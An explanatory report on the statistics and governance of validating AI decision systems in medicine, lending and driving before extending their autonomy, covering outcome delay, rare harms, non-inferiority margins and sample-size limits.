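# Validating AI decision systems with delayed outcomes before extending their autonomy

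## Why late and rare outcomes make reliability hard to show

An AI decision system is software that takes in the details of a case and decides, for example, whether to discharge a patient, renew a prescription or approve a loan. Some systems score each case with a statistical model trained on past records. Others use language models that read documents, call other programs and work through several steps. In both, the model is only one part of the system. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, also include the data, software, tools and human oversight, because faults arise where these parts interact. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it, so the action is wrong even though no component has plainly failed on its own.

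Before an organisation lets an AI decision system act with less supervision, it needs reason to believe the system is reliable. Pan and colleagues hold that a claim of reliability is meaningful only when it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and evidence. For many important decisions, the evidence is hard to get because outcomes arrive late and harmful ones are rare.

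### Levels of autonomy

A system's autonomy level is how far its decisions take effect without a person first approving each case. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026), a viewpoint article in the Journal of Medical Internet Research, proposes a five-level scale for medicine. The right-hand column gives illustrative examples, all for a blood-pressure prescription.

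| Level | Liu and Liu's name | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The system displays the patient's recent readings |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | It recommends renewing the drug |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | It prepares the order, and a clinician approves it before release |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | It renews the drug itself, within fixed limits |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | It runs the treatment over months, changing drugs and doses |

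Two of the steps change what the system can do to a patient. Moving from A1 to A2 lets the system prepare actions that are ready to carry out, but a person must still give explicit, informed approval in each case. Moving from A2 to A3 removes that requirement, and with it the last routine chance to catch a mistake before it reaches the patient.

Liu and Liu assign a level to one task paired with one action in a particular workflow, so a single product can have several levels. In the Swedish breast-screening trial reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), the software sorted mammograms for reading by one or two radiologists and also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings. On Liu and Liu's scale, the sorting arguably belongs at A3, if nobody approved each allocation, while the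 detection support belongs at A1. Evidence that the software sorts well would not show that it could safely dismiss a mammogram without a radiologist reading it.

"Wider autonomy" can therefore mean a higher level for the same action, or the same level for more kinds of case. Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) argue in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* that the AI should act alone on a defined subset of cases and support people on the rest. PHTI, a US institute that assesses health technology, uses a different scale of four levels for prescribing in *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026). It places most commercial products at the lower two levels, where the AI is assistive or semi-autonomous. Liu and Liu treat greater autonomy as optional and accept that A1 or A2 may remain the right level.

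### Outcome delay

Outcome delay is the time between a decision and the moment when anyone can know its result. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls this interval the "blind period". Its length depends on the kind of decision:

- In cancer screening, a tumour that the screening missed may come to light up to two years later, or at the next round.
- In prescribing, an allergic reaction can appear within hours, while dependence or organ damage may take months or years.
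- In lending, a personal loan often runs for three to five years, and the borrower can default at any point.
- In child protection, a child who stays at home after a report may come to harm weeks or years afterwards.
- In bail, a court usually waits months, and sometimes more than a year, to learn whether a released defendant returned for trial without a new arrest.

Card fraud has one of the shorter delays. Solozobov puts it at days or weeks, until customers report charges they did not make. Some outcomes are never observed, such as whether an applicant refused by a lender would have repaid. This is an instance of selective labels, which *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes from labels that are only delayed.

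Decisions accumulate before the outcomes of earlier ones are known. Upstart, a US company whose AI models underwrite loans for banks and investors, arranged 983,370 loans in the first half of 2026, 91% of them without any involvement from its staff, according to its *Form 10-Q/A* (2026). In the same filing, Upstart expects loans made between the spring of 2023 and early 2024 to return less than it had aimed for, but after more than two years that is still a forecast. By the time the final returns are known, the company will have made several more years of loans. Even the final returns will not measure the models' performance alone, because repayment also depends on the economy, which Upstart's models do not predict.

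A newer version may also replace the system under test before its outcomes are known. The Swedish trial enrolled women from April 2021 to December 2022 and used version 1.7 of Transpara, a commercial product. The main outcome appeared in January 2026. By then version 2.1 had been available to clinics for a year, as Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. Pan and colleagues warn that evidence from one configuration may not hold for the next, and they recommend that developers retest whatever a change affects. If outcomes take two years, a developer that updates its product every year will never have complete outcomes for the version on sale.

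While an organisation waits for outcomes, it can monitor other things, such as whether incoming cases still resemble earlier ones. Solozobov tested such monitors on card-fraud data with artificial changes added. They detected every change to the mix of incoming transactions but missed those where the transactions looked the same and only their link to fraud had changed.

### Rare harm, and why accuracy misleads

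The base rate is how often the harmful outcome occurs among the cases decided. When it is low, most results are weak evidence of reliability, because a careless system would have got those cases right too.

A false negative is a case that the system passes as safe but that turns out to be harmful, and a false positive is one that it flags as dangerous but that would have been harmless. Accuracy, the share of all cases that the system gets right, gives both errors equal weight. The table compares three hypothetical systems on the same 10,000 cases, 100 (1%) of which are harmful.

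| System | Harmful cases caught | False negatives | False positives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags anyone | 0 | 100 | 0 | 99.0% |
| Flags sparingly | 60 | 40 | 60 | 99.0% |
| Flags freely | 90 | 10 | 200 | 97.9% |

The first system does nothing and is 99% accurate, the same as the second, which prevents more than half of the harm. The third catches the most cases but has the lowest accuracy. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for clinicians, warns of the same problem in screening for rare conditions, because a model that always predicts the more common answer will be highly accurate but clinically worthless.

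Which of the three systems is best depends on how much harm each kind of error does. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from ovarian surgery. Surgeons often recommend the more extensive operation once the chance of cancer reaches 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. If the same ratio applied to the systems in the table, the third would be clearly the best, because it catches 30 more harmful cases than the second and raises 140 more false alarms, fewer than five for each extra case caught. But the acceptable ratio is a judgement. Clinicians from different countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%, so some would accept 19 unnecessary operations for each necessary one and others fewer than two.

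A low base rate also means that a large share of alarms are false, even when the system is good. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis of software that detects bleeding inside the skull, estimates that 40 to 50% of alerts are false among unselected emergency patients. Fewer than 2% of the scans that the software clears contain a bleed. For heart tracings, the German-language article *AI-Assisted ECG diagnostics* warns that more than 95% of positive findings can be false where the disease is rare, even if the algorithm separates sick from healthy patients well. Such a tool may still help decide whom a doctor should see first, but it would be a poor basis for starting treatment without a doctor.

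Chance also makes reliability hard to show, because a system that has made few errors so far may be safe or may have been lucky. An upper confidence bound quantifies this uncertainty by giving the highest error rate still reasonably compatible with the results. More exactly, a method that produces 95% bounds will set the bound above the true rate at least 95 times in 100.

Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, uses such a bound to decide when software may approve card payments alone. In one of his simulations, on records of online purchases, 85 of 6,643 randomly audited payments were fraudulent, an error rate of 1.28% against a permitted maximum of 2%. Deng made the upper bound strict because his method tests many thresholds on many days. The bound was 1.91%, so the software could approve payments alone. By the same formula, a tenth as many audits with the same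 share of fraud would have given a bound of nearly 4%, and the payments would have stayed with human reviewers.

### Agreement, correctness and effect

A test of a decision system can measure three different things, and people who report a good result do not always make clear which one they measured.

Agreement is how often the AI decides as people do. It is cheap to measure, since nobody has to wait for an outcome, but it treats the human decision as the right answer. Larsen and colleagues ran Transpara on 117,709 Norwegian mammograms from 2009 to 2018, each of which two radiologists had already read. In 200 cases the screening had found no cancer and one appeared within two years. Version 1.7 had given 90 of those 200 its highest risk score. A test of agreement would mark most of the 90 against the software. (A high score does not prove that a radiologist could have found the tumour. The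 software gave the same score to about a tenth of all the mammograms, and most of those women had no cancer.)

Correctness is how often the decision matches what later happened, and here the measured rate depends heavily on which outcomes are known. Of the 737 cancers that the radiologists had found at screening, version 1.7 gave the top score to 87.1% and version 2.1 to 93.5%. Among the 200 that surfaced later, the figures were 45.0% and 44.5%. The update brought no gain on these missed cancers, although the early results alone would have suggested one.

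Effect is what changes for people when the AI's decision is the one carried out. A system can predict correctly and still do harm. Suppose a model predicts that certain patients will do badly, and doctors respond by withholding a treatment that would have helped. The patients then do badly, so the prediction looks sound. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) mathematically describes a class of models that still separate high-risk from low-risk patients after deployment, even though decisions based on them leave a group of patients worse off.

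Outcome records can also make a system look less accurate than it is. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of how organisations run AI systems in practice, points out that a warning may prompt a treatment that prevents the predicted event. The correct warning then goes into the records as a false alarm. Leaving some flagged patients untreated would show how often the warnings are right, but doing so is often unethical.

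A good score for correctness does not by itself justify letting a system decide, and Van Calster and colleagues make the same point about statistical performance measures in general. The most direct way to measure a system's effect is to randomly assign cases to the AI-supported process or the existing one and compare what happens to the people. The Swedish trial did this, but it measured the effect of AI combined with radiologists, so it cannot show what the software would do without them.

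### When outcomes are both late and rare

Either difficulty alone is manageable. If harm is rare but shows at once, an organisation can collect a great many cases quickly, and if harm is common but shows late, a small early batch is enough to reveal a bad system. When harm is both rare and late, a small batch may miss it, and the outcomes of a larger batch can't be collected quickly.

Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases a week, each outcome takes a year to appear, and one decision in a thousand causes serious harm. By the time the first week's results are complete, the system will have decided about 52,000 cases, and about 52 people will have been harmed or will be harmed later. Those first results will be weak evidence of how often the system causes harm. A batch of 1,000 decisions has a 37% chance of containing no serious harm, and the chance would still be 14% if the rate of harm were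 twice as high.

The Swedish trial had the same problem on a larger scale. It included almost 106,000 women and took nearly five years from the first enrolment to the published result, yet the comparison depended on roughly 175 cancers that appeared between screenings. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Gommers and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer such cancers with AI to 18% more, which narrowly excludes the 20% increase they had set in advance as the limit.

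Deng simulated audits on two days of European card payments to measure how delay and rarity combine. In the test data, 211 of 140,021 payments were fraudulent, about 0.15%, and he allowed automatic approval only where the evidence put fraud below 0.1%. Auditors checked one payment in ten. When their findings were available immediately, the evidence was sufficient in 25.4% of the hourly periods. That share fell to 12.1% with a three-hour delay and 2.9% with a seven-hour delay, and real fraud reports take far longer to arrive.

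He also proves that more data of the same kind cannot close the gap completely. The records up to today could be the same whether every automated decision now awaiting its outcome is right or every one is wrong. Past outcomes can bound present risk only with an assumption about how fast the risk can change, and the records alone cannot confirm that assumption.

### The order of the work

An organisation that wants to widen a system's autonomy under these conditions has to start before it has any results. It first decides which harm counts, what to compare the AI against (usually current human practice), and how much worsening it would accept (the margin). It then works out how many cases and how much time it would need for a convincing answer. Next, it tests the system without putting anyone at risk, first on past cases with known outcomes and then on live cases that people still decide as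 usual. While the outcomes of live cases are pending, it can use early signals in place of some of them, and sequential tests let it check results as they arrive without raising the risk of a false conclusion. It widens autonomy only after these steps, and in stages, as Utah has done in its pilots of AI prescription renewal. After each stage it keeps monitoring the system and remains able to reduce its autonomy.

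## Setting the standard before testing

An organisation that picks its standard after seeing the results can nearly always find one that the system meets. Organisations therefore have to write the standard down before testing, in enough detail that nobody can reinterpret it later.

At a hypothetical clinic, specialists read each referral and decide which patients to discharge without an appointment. They discharge 2,000 patients a month this way, and for simplicity the example counts only these decisions. Of the discharged patients, 1% receive a serious diagnosis within 12 months, which is about 20 late diagnoses among each month's patients. The clinic wants an AI to decide instead. It has set a margin of 0.5 percentage points, so it would accept a rate of up to 1.5% from the AI, or up to 30 late diagnoses. Later examples use the same clinic and numbers.

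### What to write down

| What to fix | In the example | How a later change could produce a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Discharge without a specialist seeing the patient or approving the decision | Include cases in which a specialist corrected the AI first |
| Population and conditions | Adults with a complete referral; one version of the software | Drop a type of patient on whom the AI did badly |
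| Harm and time window | Any diagnosis on a fixed list within 12 months | Stop counting at six months, or strike a disease off the list |
| Comparator | The clinic's own specialists, deciding similar cases in the same period | Switch to an earlier year in which specialists missed more |
| Margin | 0.5 percentage points | Widen it, or restate it as a ratio if that is more lenient |
| Who decides | A named committee independent of the developer | Let the project team settle disputed diagnoses once it knows which cases were the AI's |

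Liu and Liu propose two documents for this purpose. An "automation scope of practice" records what the system may do and under what conditions, and an "autonomy safety case" links that authority to the evidence and the remaining risks.

A close real counterpart to the clinic is DERM, commercial software that assesses photographs of suspicious skin lesions and helps NHS clinics decide who needs a dermatologist. NICE assesses health technology for the NHS, and its *Committee discussion* records how it weighed the evidence on DERM. The company's NHS data covered 85,955 lesions and gave DERM a sensitivity of 97%, meaning that it flagged 97% of cancers. But only 27,747 of the lesions had been assessed by a recent version of the software and had a final outcome usable for that calculation, and about a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway were not eligible for DERM. Anyone who already knew the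 outcomes could shift the 97% by changing which lesions were eligible or which ones counted in the calculation.

The choice of judge matters as well. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) cites a test in children's medicine in which AI judges agreed with physicians on a graded safety scale. When prompted for a pass or a fail instead, the judges passed 89 to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

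### Choosing the comparator

A system is usually compared with average current practice, because this shows whether people would be worse off than they are now. But the average can be a low bar. The British government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) explains that the average for human drivers includes people who are drunk or distracted. British law sets a higher standard for self-driving vehicles. *Statement of safety principles* (2024), a section of the Automated Vehicles Act, refers to the safety of "careful and competent human drivers".

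The best practitioners would be an even more demanding comparator, but they are hard to identify when harm is rare. Suppose the clinic has 20 equally skilled specialists who each discharge 1,200 patients a year. Each would average 12 late diagnoses a year, but by luck alone the best record among them would typically be about six. To match that record consistently, an AI would have to average half as many late diagnoses as any of the specialists.

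Where no outcome is available, a panel of experts can review each case and supply a verdict. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* treats clinicians' agreed labels as a reference standard only if they are set in advance and independently of the system under test. Otherwise a study can report agreement with the clinicians but not accuracy. A panel also has more time per case than a working clinic, so an AI that is less accurate than the panel may still match the existing service. The panel needs more than one expert. NICE was concerned that in one DERM study a single dermatologist supplied the reference diagnosis for every lesion that was not biopsied.

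Where patients would otherwise wait many months or see nobody, the fair comparator may be no service. Almost any useful system can beat that, and the shortage may be temporary, so a pass on this basis should lapse when specialists become available. For comparisons of relative benefit or of risk, the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) usually favours the best available treatment as the comparator. The comparator must also be worth matching. *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on drug trials, warns that being no worse than a treatment that had no effect proves nothing.

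DERM looks quite different against different comparators. Specificity here is the share of harmless lesions that each correctly clears.

| Comparator | Sensitivity: DERM / dermatologists | Specificity: DERM / dermatologists |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists judging photographs | 94.0% / 97.0% | 73.3% / 71.9% |
| Dermatologists seeing patients face to face | 96.0% / 93.8% | 45.0% / 77.4% |

DERM caught slightly more cancers than face-to-face care but referred far more healthy people. It caught slightly fewer cancers than assessment from photographs, though it did not refer far more healthy people in that comparison.

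The AI and the people it is compared with must also assess similar patients. *AI Shown to Outperform Human Experts for Skin Cancer Detection*, published by Skin Analytics, which makes the AI system DERM, reports that 99.8% of the lesions DERM cleared were free of cancer, against 98.9% for dermatologists. Those percentages depend on how common cancer was in each group as well as on skill.

Finally, the measure has to fit the decision. In one NHS trust, Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, found a sensitivity of 95.3% for DERM and 88.5% for dermatologists. But they credited the dermatologists only when the first diagnosis on the form was cancer. All the lesions in the comparison had gone for biopsy, so the dermatologists had not sent any of those cancers home. (They may have missed others among patients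 who had no biopsy.)

### Testing for non-inferiority

A non-inferiority test asks whether the new option is worse by less than the margin. Let *p*<sub>A</sub> be the rate of late diagnoses under the AI, *p*<sub>C</sub> the rate under the specialists, and Δ the margin. The test starts from the assumption that the AI is unacceptably worse, and the data have to overturn it:

- Assumption to overturn: *p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>C</sub> ≥ Δ
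- Claim to establish: *p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>C</sub> < Δ

The clinic calculates a 95% confidence interval for the difference and accepts the claim only if the upper end lies below Δ. An AI whose true rate sits exactly at the margin then has about a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. Three possible results, adapted from the FDA guidance, show how this works with a margin of 0.5 points:

| AI rate minus specialists' rate | 95% confidence interval | Conclusion |
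|---|---|---|
| +0.1 points | −0.2 to +0.4 | Pass |
| +0.1 points | −0.4 to +0.6 | Not shown, because the AI may be unacceptably worse |
| +0.25 points | +0.05 to +0.45 | Pass, although the AI is worse than the specialists |

A small study will rarely find a significant difference even when one exists, so a finding of "no significant difference" does not show that a system has passed. NICE noted that neither DERM study in the earlier table had tested for equivalence, although *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence as a medical device* describes the photograph study as a non-inferiority trial. The committee took some reassurance from the overlapping confidence intervals. But DERM's interval in the photograph study ran from 84.7% to 98.1%, so DERM could have been missing as many as 15% of cancers.

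The European Medicines Agency warns that careless work makes a pass more likely because it tends to make the two options look alike. Suppose the AI's true rate is 1.8% and the specialists' is 1%, but the clinic hears of only half the diagnoses because other hospitals make the rest. The clinic will record 0.9% and 0.5%, so the difference shrinks from 0.8 percentage points to 0.4, which is inside the margin.

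### Justifying the margin

Setting a margin means deciding how much extra harm is acceptable, so the reasons for it should come from the people affected. The European Medicines Agency recommends consulting experts and patients, and looking at which differences researchers in earlier trials treated as too small to matter. If no feasible trial could rule out an important difference, the agency wants sponsors to say so instead of choosing an "arbitrary achievable margin".

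Some AI research bases the margin on the precision of its measurements instead. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision models, uses 2 percentage points of accuracy because its 2,000 test items were too few to detect a smaller difference. It advises a smaller margin where a wrong action is much worse than a review. *Operon-S1* (2026), which tests a controller for biomedical research agents, ties the margin to the variation between repeated runs, so noisier benchmarks get more lenient margins. That may be tolerable when comparing software on benchmarks, but a clinic that did the same would be accepting more harm to patients because its measurements were poor.

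Specialists disagree about whether other advantages can justify a wider margin. White, Quartagno and colleagues (2025) accept in *Tackling control risk problems in non-inferiority trials* that they can. They describe OVIVA, a trial of antibiotics for bone and joint infections, whose investigators expected treatment to fail in 5% of patients on intravenous drugs but would accept up to 10% on oral drugs, partly because patients could go home sooner. Under the European draft, sponsors may not widen the margin because of an advantage they only assume, and should demonstrate that advantage separately.

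The European position is the safer one for the clinic. The clinic's main argument for the AI would be that it frees specialists for sicker patients, but clinical experts who advised NICE doubted that DERM would free much time, because many patients might move from the urgent queue to the routine one.

### Absolute and relative margins

The clinic's absolute margin allows the AI's rate to exceed the specialists' rate by up to 0.5 percentage points, whatever their rate is. A relative margin would instead allow the AI up to 1.5 times their rate. The two limits are the same only if the specialists' rate is 1%, as the clinic expects.

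| Specialists' actual rate | Highest AI rate, absolute margin | Highest AI rate, relative margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.5% | 1.0% (double) | 0.75% |
| 0.2% | 0.7% (3.5 times) | 0.3% |

The same data can pass a test based on the difference in failure rates and fail one based on their ratio. White and colleagues imagine a trial with 24 failures among 400 patients on the new treatment and 20 among 400 on the old one. The investigators had expected a failure rate of 5% on the old treatment and would accept less than 10% on the new one. The difference is 1 percentage point, with an upper confidence limit of 4.2, which is within the margin of 5 points. The ratio is 1.20, but its upper limit of 2.14 exceeds the margin of 2.

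Event rates in trials are often lower than expected. *Assessment of Noninferiority Margins in Cardiovascular Medicine Trials* (Greco, Spagnolo and colleagues, 2024) rescaled the absolute margins in 48 comparisons to the event rates the trials observed. This changed eleven verdicts, ten of which had been passes. In the TREAT trial, the investigators expected an event rate of 1.2% in the comparison group and set a margin of 1 percentage point, but the observed rate was 0.69%. The upper limit of the difference was 0.58 points, so the trial passed easily. With a rescaled margin of about 0.57 points, it would have narrowly failed.

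An absolute margin caps the number of extra people harmed, while a relative one protects a standard that current practice has reached. The clinic could require the AI to meet both, though this would require a larger test. White and colleagues recommend writing down in advance how the margin will change if the comparator's rate is not as expected, who will change it, and on what evidence. Partway through OVIVA, the overall failure rate was 12.5%, and the investigators widened the margin from 5 to 7.5 percentage points with the agreement of three committees. White and colleagues consider such a change legitimate if it is based on the overall rate or the comparator's rate, but not if it takes the new treatment's results into account. Even a legitimate change can raise the risk of a false pass, so the analysis then needs a stricter threshold.

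### Harm hidden by the average

Suppose 100 of the clinic's 2,000 patients belong to a group that the AI handles badly. In this group, 5% later receive a serious diagnosis, compared with 0.9% of everyone else. The overall rate is 1.1%, which is well inside the margin. But if the specialists' rate for this group was also 1%, the group's risk is five times as high under the AI.

Under the draft British principles for self-driving vehicles, manufacturers should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". A clinic can name the groups that matter before the test and set a limit on risk for each. If it checks dozens of groups afterwards, some will look bad by chance, and a team that wants the system to pass can dismiss a real problem as chance too.

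Often there are too few cases to judge how well a system performs for a group. In the two DERM studies, 0% and 1% of participants had black skin. The company's later data showed no missed cancers in people with brown or black skin, but NICE considered the numbers too small and recommended that a health professional also review these patients' cases. Keeping the system at a lower autonomy level for a group also has a drawback. According to the company, clinicians are less accurate on darker skin, and these patients more often end up on routine waiting lists.

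### Consistency across repeated runs

A system built on a language model can give different answers to the same case. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this separately from accuracy. They run each task several times, calculate the share of successful runs *p*<sub>t</sub> for each task *t*, and average over all *T* tasks:

*C* = (1/*T*) Σ (2*p*<sub>t</sub> − 1)²

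A task's consistency score is 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if the runs split evenly. Two systems that are both 80% accurate can therefore differ in consistency. If the first always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest, its consistency is 1. If the second succeeds in four out of five runs on every task, its consistency is only 0.36. The first system's failures are repeatable, so people can look for a pattern and route those cases elsewhere, whereas the second may fail on any case.

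Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on every task in two benchmarks, one for general assistance and one for customer service. Consistency was modest throughout, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Rewording the instructions also changed many models' results. These two benchmarks cannot show how consistent a model would be on medical referrals, so the clinic would need to repeat the test on its own cases.

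Rabanser and colleagues argue that the required reliability should rise with autonomy. The clinic's standard should therefore specify how many times the AI runs each case and what happens when its answers differ. For example, any disagreement could send the patient to a specialist. Without these rules, the team could rerun the test and report the best result. High consistency alone is not enough, because a system that wrongly discharges the same cancer patient every time is perfectly consistent.

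### The costs of the two errors

The clinic can err by extending autonomy to a system that is too dangerous or by withholding it from one that is better than the specialists. If the AI's true rate is 2%, a year of autonomous decisions will lead to 240 extra late diagnoses, and by the end of it the first month's results will only just be complete. If its true rate is 0.5%, a year's delay will mean 120 late diagnoses that the AI would have avoided, and probably nobody will file an incident report about them.

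DERM illustrates both risks. Earnshaw and colleagues found four cancers in patients whose lesions DERM had judged benign, and who would have gone home if a dermatologist had not checked the images. They concluded that removing human review may be premature. In the same three months, DERM and human review together avoided in-person assessments for 274 of 1,230 lesions. That capacity matters because only 6% of urgent skin referrals in the UK turn out to be cancer and, according to NICE, English dermatology had a backlog of 441,000 appointments in 2024.

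The British government makes a similar argument about vehicles. It expects a standard above "careful and competent" to delay deployment and its safety benefits. It cites research by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the US, reporting 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers. Some people who responded to an earlier consultation thought the proposed standard was too low for machines that never tire.

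Non-inferiority tests usually guard more strictly against false passes than false failures. They typically allow a 2.5% chance of passing a system that is exactly at the margin, but a 10 or 20% chance of failing one that is as good as the comparator. That caution makes sense where harm is irreversible and a delay does little harm. Where people are suffering from the delay, the clinic may reasonably accept a higher risk of a false pass, provided it decides this before the test. It can also reduce the harm from waiting by using the AI with human approval in the meantime. NICE's assessors estimated that professional review could raise DERM's sensitivity from 95% to about 98%, though the review would use some of the time that the software was meant to save.

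## How many cases and how much time are needed

The number of cases a test needs depends mainly on how often decisions cause harm. A thousand cases may be plenty if one decision in ten causes harm, but nearly useless if one in ten thousand does. The delay before outcomes are known adds a fixed wait to the time it takes to collect the cases.

### When no harm has appeared

Suppose an AI has decided *n* cases, every outcome is known, and none was harmful. If the true rate of harm is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

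- (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05
- *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
- *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when many were reporting no deaths or complications in their series of endoscopic operations. The rule works for more than about 30 cases. For the stricter 2.5% error rate used in non-inferiority tests, the 3 becomes 3.7.

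A single harm raises the bound considerably. The calculation then uses the chance of seeing at most one harm, which is about *e*<sup>−*np*</sup>(1 + *np*). This falls to 5% when *np* is 4.74, so the bound is 4.74/*n*. With two harms it is 6.3/*n*.

| Cases with known outcomes | Bound after no harm | After one harm | After two harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.38% | 0.50% |
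| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.21% |

If a team plans for 1,250 cases with no harms but sees one, it would have needed almost 2,000 cases to reach the same bound on the harm rate.

When harm is as common as late diagnosis is at the clinic, the test has to be large enough to allow for some. The AI's rate must be below 1.5%, and by the rule of three, 200 discharges without a late diagnosis would establish that bound. But an AI that matched the specialists' 1% rate would average two late diagnoses in 200 discharges and have only a 13% chance of none. If the clinic required none, it would reject this good system about seven times out of eight.

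### Comparing two groups

The simplest way to compare the AI with the clinic's specialists is to assign each patient at random to one or the other. The number of patients needed in each group is approximately:

*n* = (*z*<sub>α</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>)² × [*p*<sub>A</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>A</sub>) + *p*<sub>C</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>C</sub>)] / (Δ − (*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>C</sub>))²

As before, *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>C</sub> are the rates under the AI and the specialists, and Δ is the margin. The *z* values come from the normal distribution and set the two error rates. The usual 2.5% risk of a false pass gives *z*<sub>α</sub> = 1.96. A 90% chance of passing an AI that is as good as the specialists, known as 90% power, gives *z*<sub>β</sub> = 1.28. The square of their sum is about 10.5. If both true rates are 1%, the clinic needs:

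*n* = 10.5 × 0.0198 / 0.005² ≈ 8,300 patients per group

At 2,000 discharges a month, the two groups take about eight months to fill. The last patients then need 12 months of follow-up, so the result arrives after about 20 months. Each group should contain about 83 late diagnoses.

The clinic will have assigned every patient before the first month's outcomes are complete. If the AI's true rate is 2%, the test will cause about 83 extra late diagnoses, although using a sequential test and stopping early might prevent some of them. This is a strong reason to finish the tests that put nobody at risk before randomising anyone.

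The next table shows how the numbers change, still assuming that the AI is exactly as good as the specialists and that the clinic discharges 2,000 patients a month.

| Rate of late diagnosis | Margin (percentage points) | Patients per group | Months of intake | Months until the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 8,300 | 8 | 20 |
| 1% | 1.0 | 2,100 | 2 | 14 |
| 1% | 0.25 | 33,300 | 33 | 45 |
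| 2% | 0.5 | 16,500 | 16 | 28 |
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 4,200 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 84,000 | 84 | 96 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of patients needed. A lower base rate reduces the number if the margin stays at 0.5 points, but at a base rate of 0.5% that margin would let the AI double the rate of harm. If the margin stays at half the base rate, harm that is ten times rarer requires ten times as many patients. Reaching the number in the last row would take seven years of intake, and the software would almost certainly change in that time.

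The number of patients needed also depends on the AI's true rate. If it is 0.8%, about 3,800 patients per group are enough, but if it is 1.2%, which is still inside the margin, the clinic needs about 25,400 per group. Nobody knows the true rate beforehand, and a team that assumes its AI is better than the specialists will plan too small a test if the two are equal.

The clinic could run a smaller test by sending every patient to the AI and comparing the result with a fixed limit of 1.5%. This needs about 4,200 patients and two months of intake. But it treats the specialists' 1% as exactly known and unchanging, so a change in the kind of patient referred could make a bad AI pass or a good one fail. Accepting 80% power would reduce the two-group test by a quarter, but an equally good AI would then fail one time in five. All these figures count only patients whose outcomes the clinic learns.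 If it loses track of a tenth of the patients it enrols, it must enrol about 9,200 per group, and the loss may also bias the comparison if the missing patients differ from the rest.

### The limits of testing

For the rarest and most serious failures, the testing needed would take too long to be practical. In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that ordinary statistical methods require impractical amounts of testing for software on which lives depend. A common target for the most critical aircraft systems is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years for a thousand copies running day and night. Butler and Finelli also concluded that excessive testing would still be needed with reliability growth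 models, which predict future failures from how quickly failures decline as engineers fix faults.

In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that if assessors begin with no idea of the failure rate, then after *t* hours without a failure, the chance of another *s* hours without one is about *t*/(*t* + *s*). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is only about even. The same formula works for decisions. To be 95% sure that the next 2,000 discharges will cause no late diagnosis, the clinic would first need 38,000 discharges without one.

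*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. It used the 2013 US rates for human drivers, which were 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million |
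| Rate measured to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Rate 20% below the human rate, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Measuring a failure rate to within 20% takes about 96 failures whatever the rate is, so the distance needed grows quickly as failures become rarer. Smaller improvements also take more driving to demonstrate, and showing that a car is 5% safer than human drivers would take 215 billion miles. These figures are optimistic because Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as known exactly. They concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" and recommended simulation, pilot studies and regulations that adapt as evidence arrives.

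### What driverless fleets can now show

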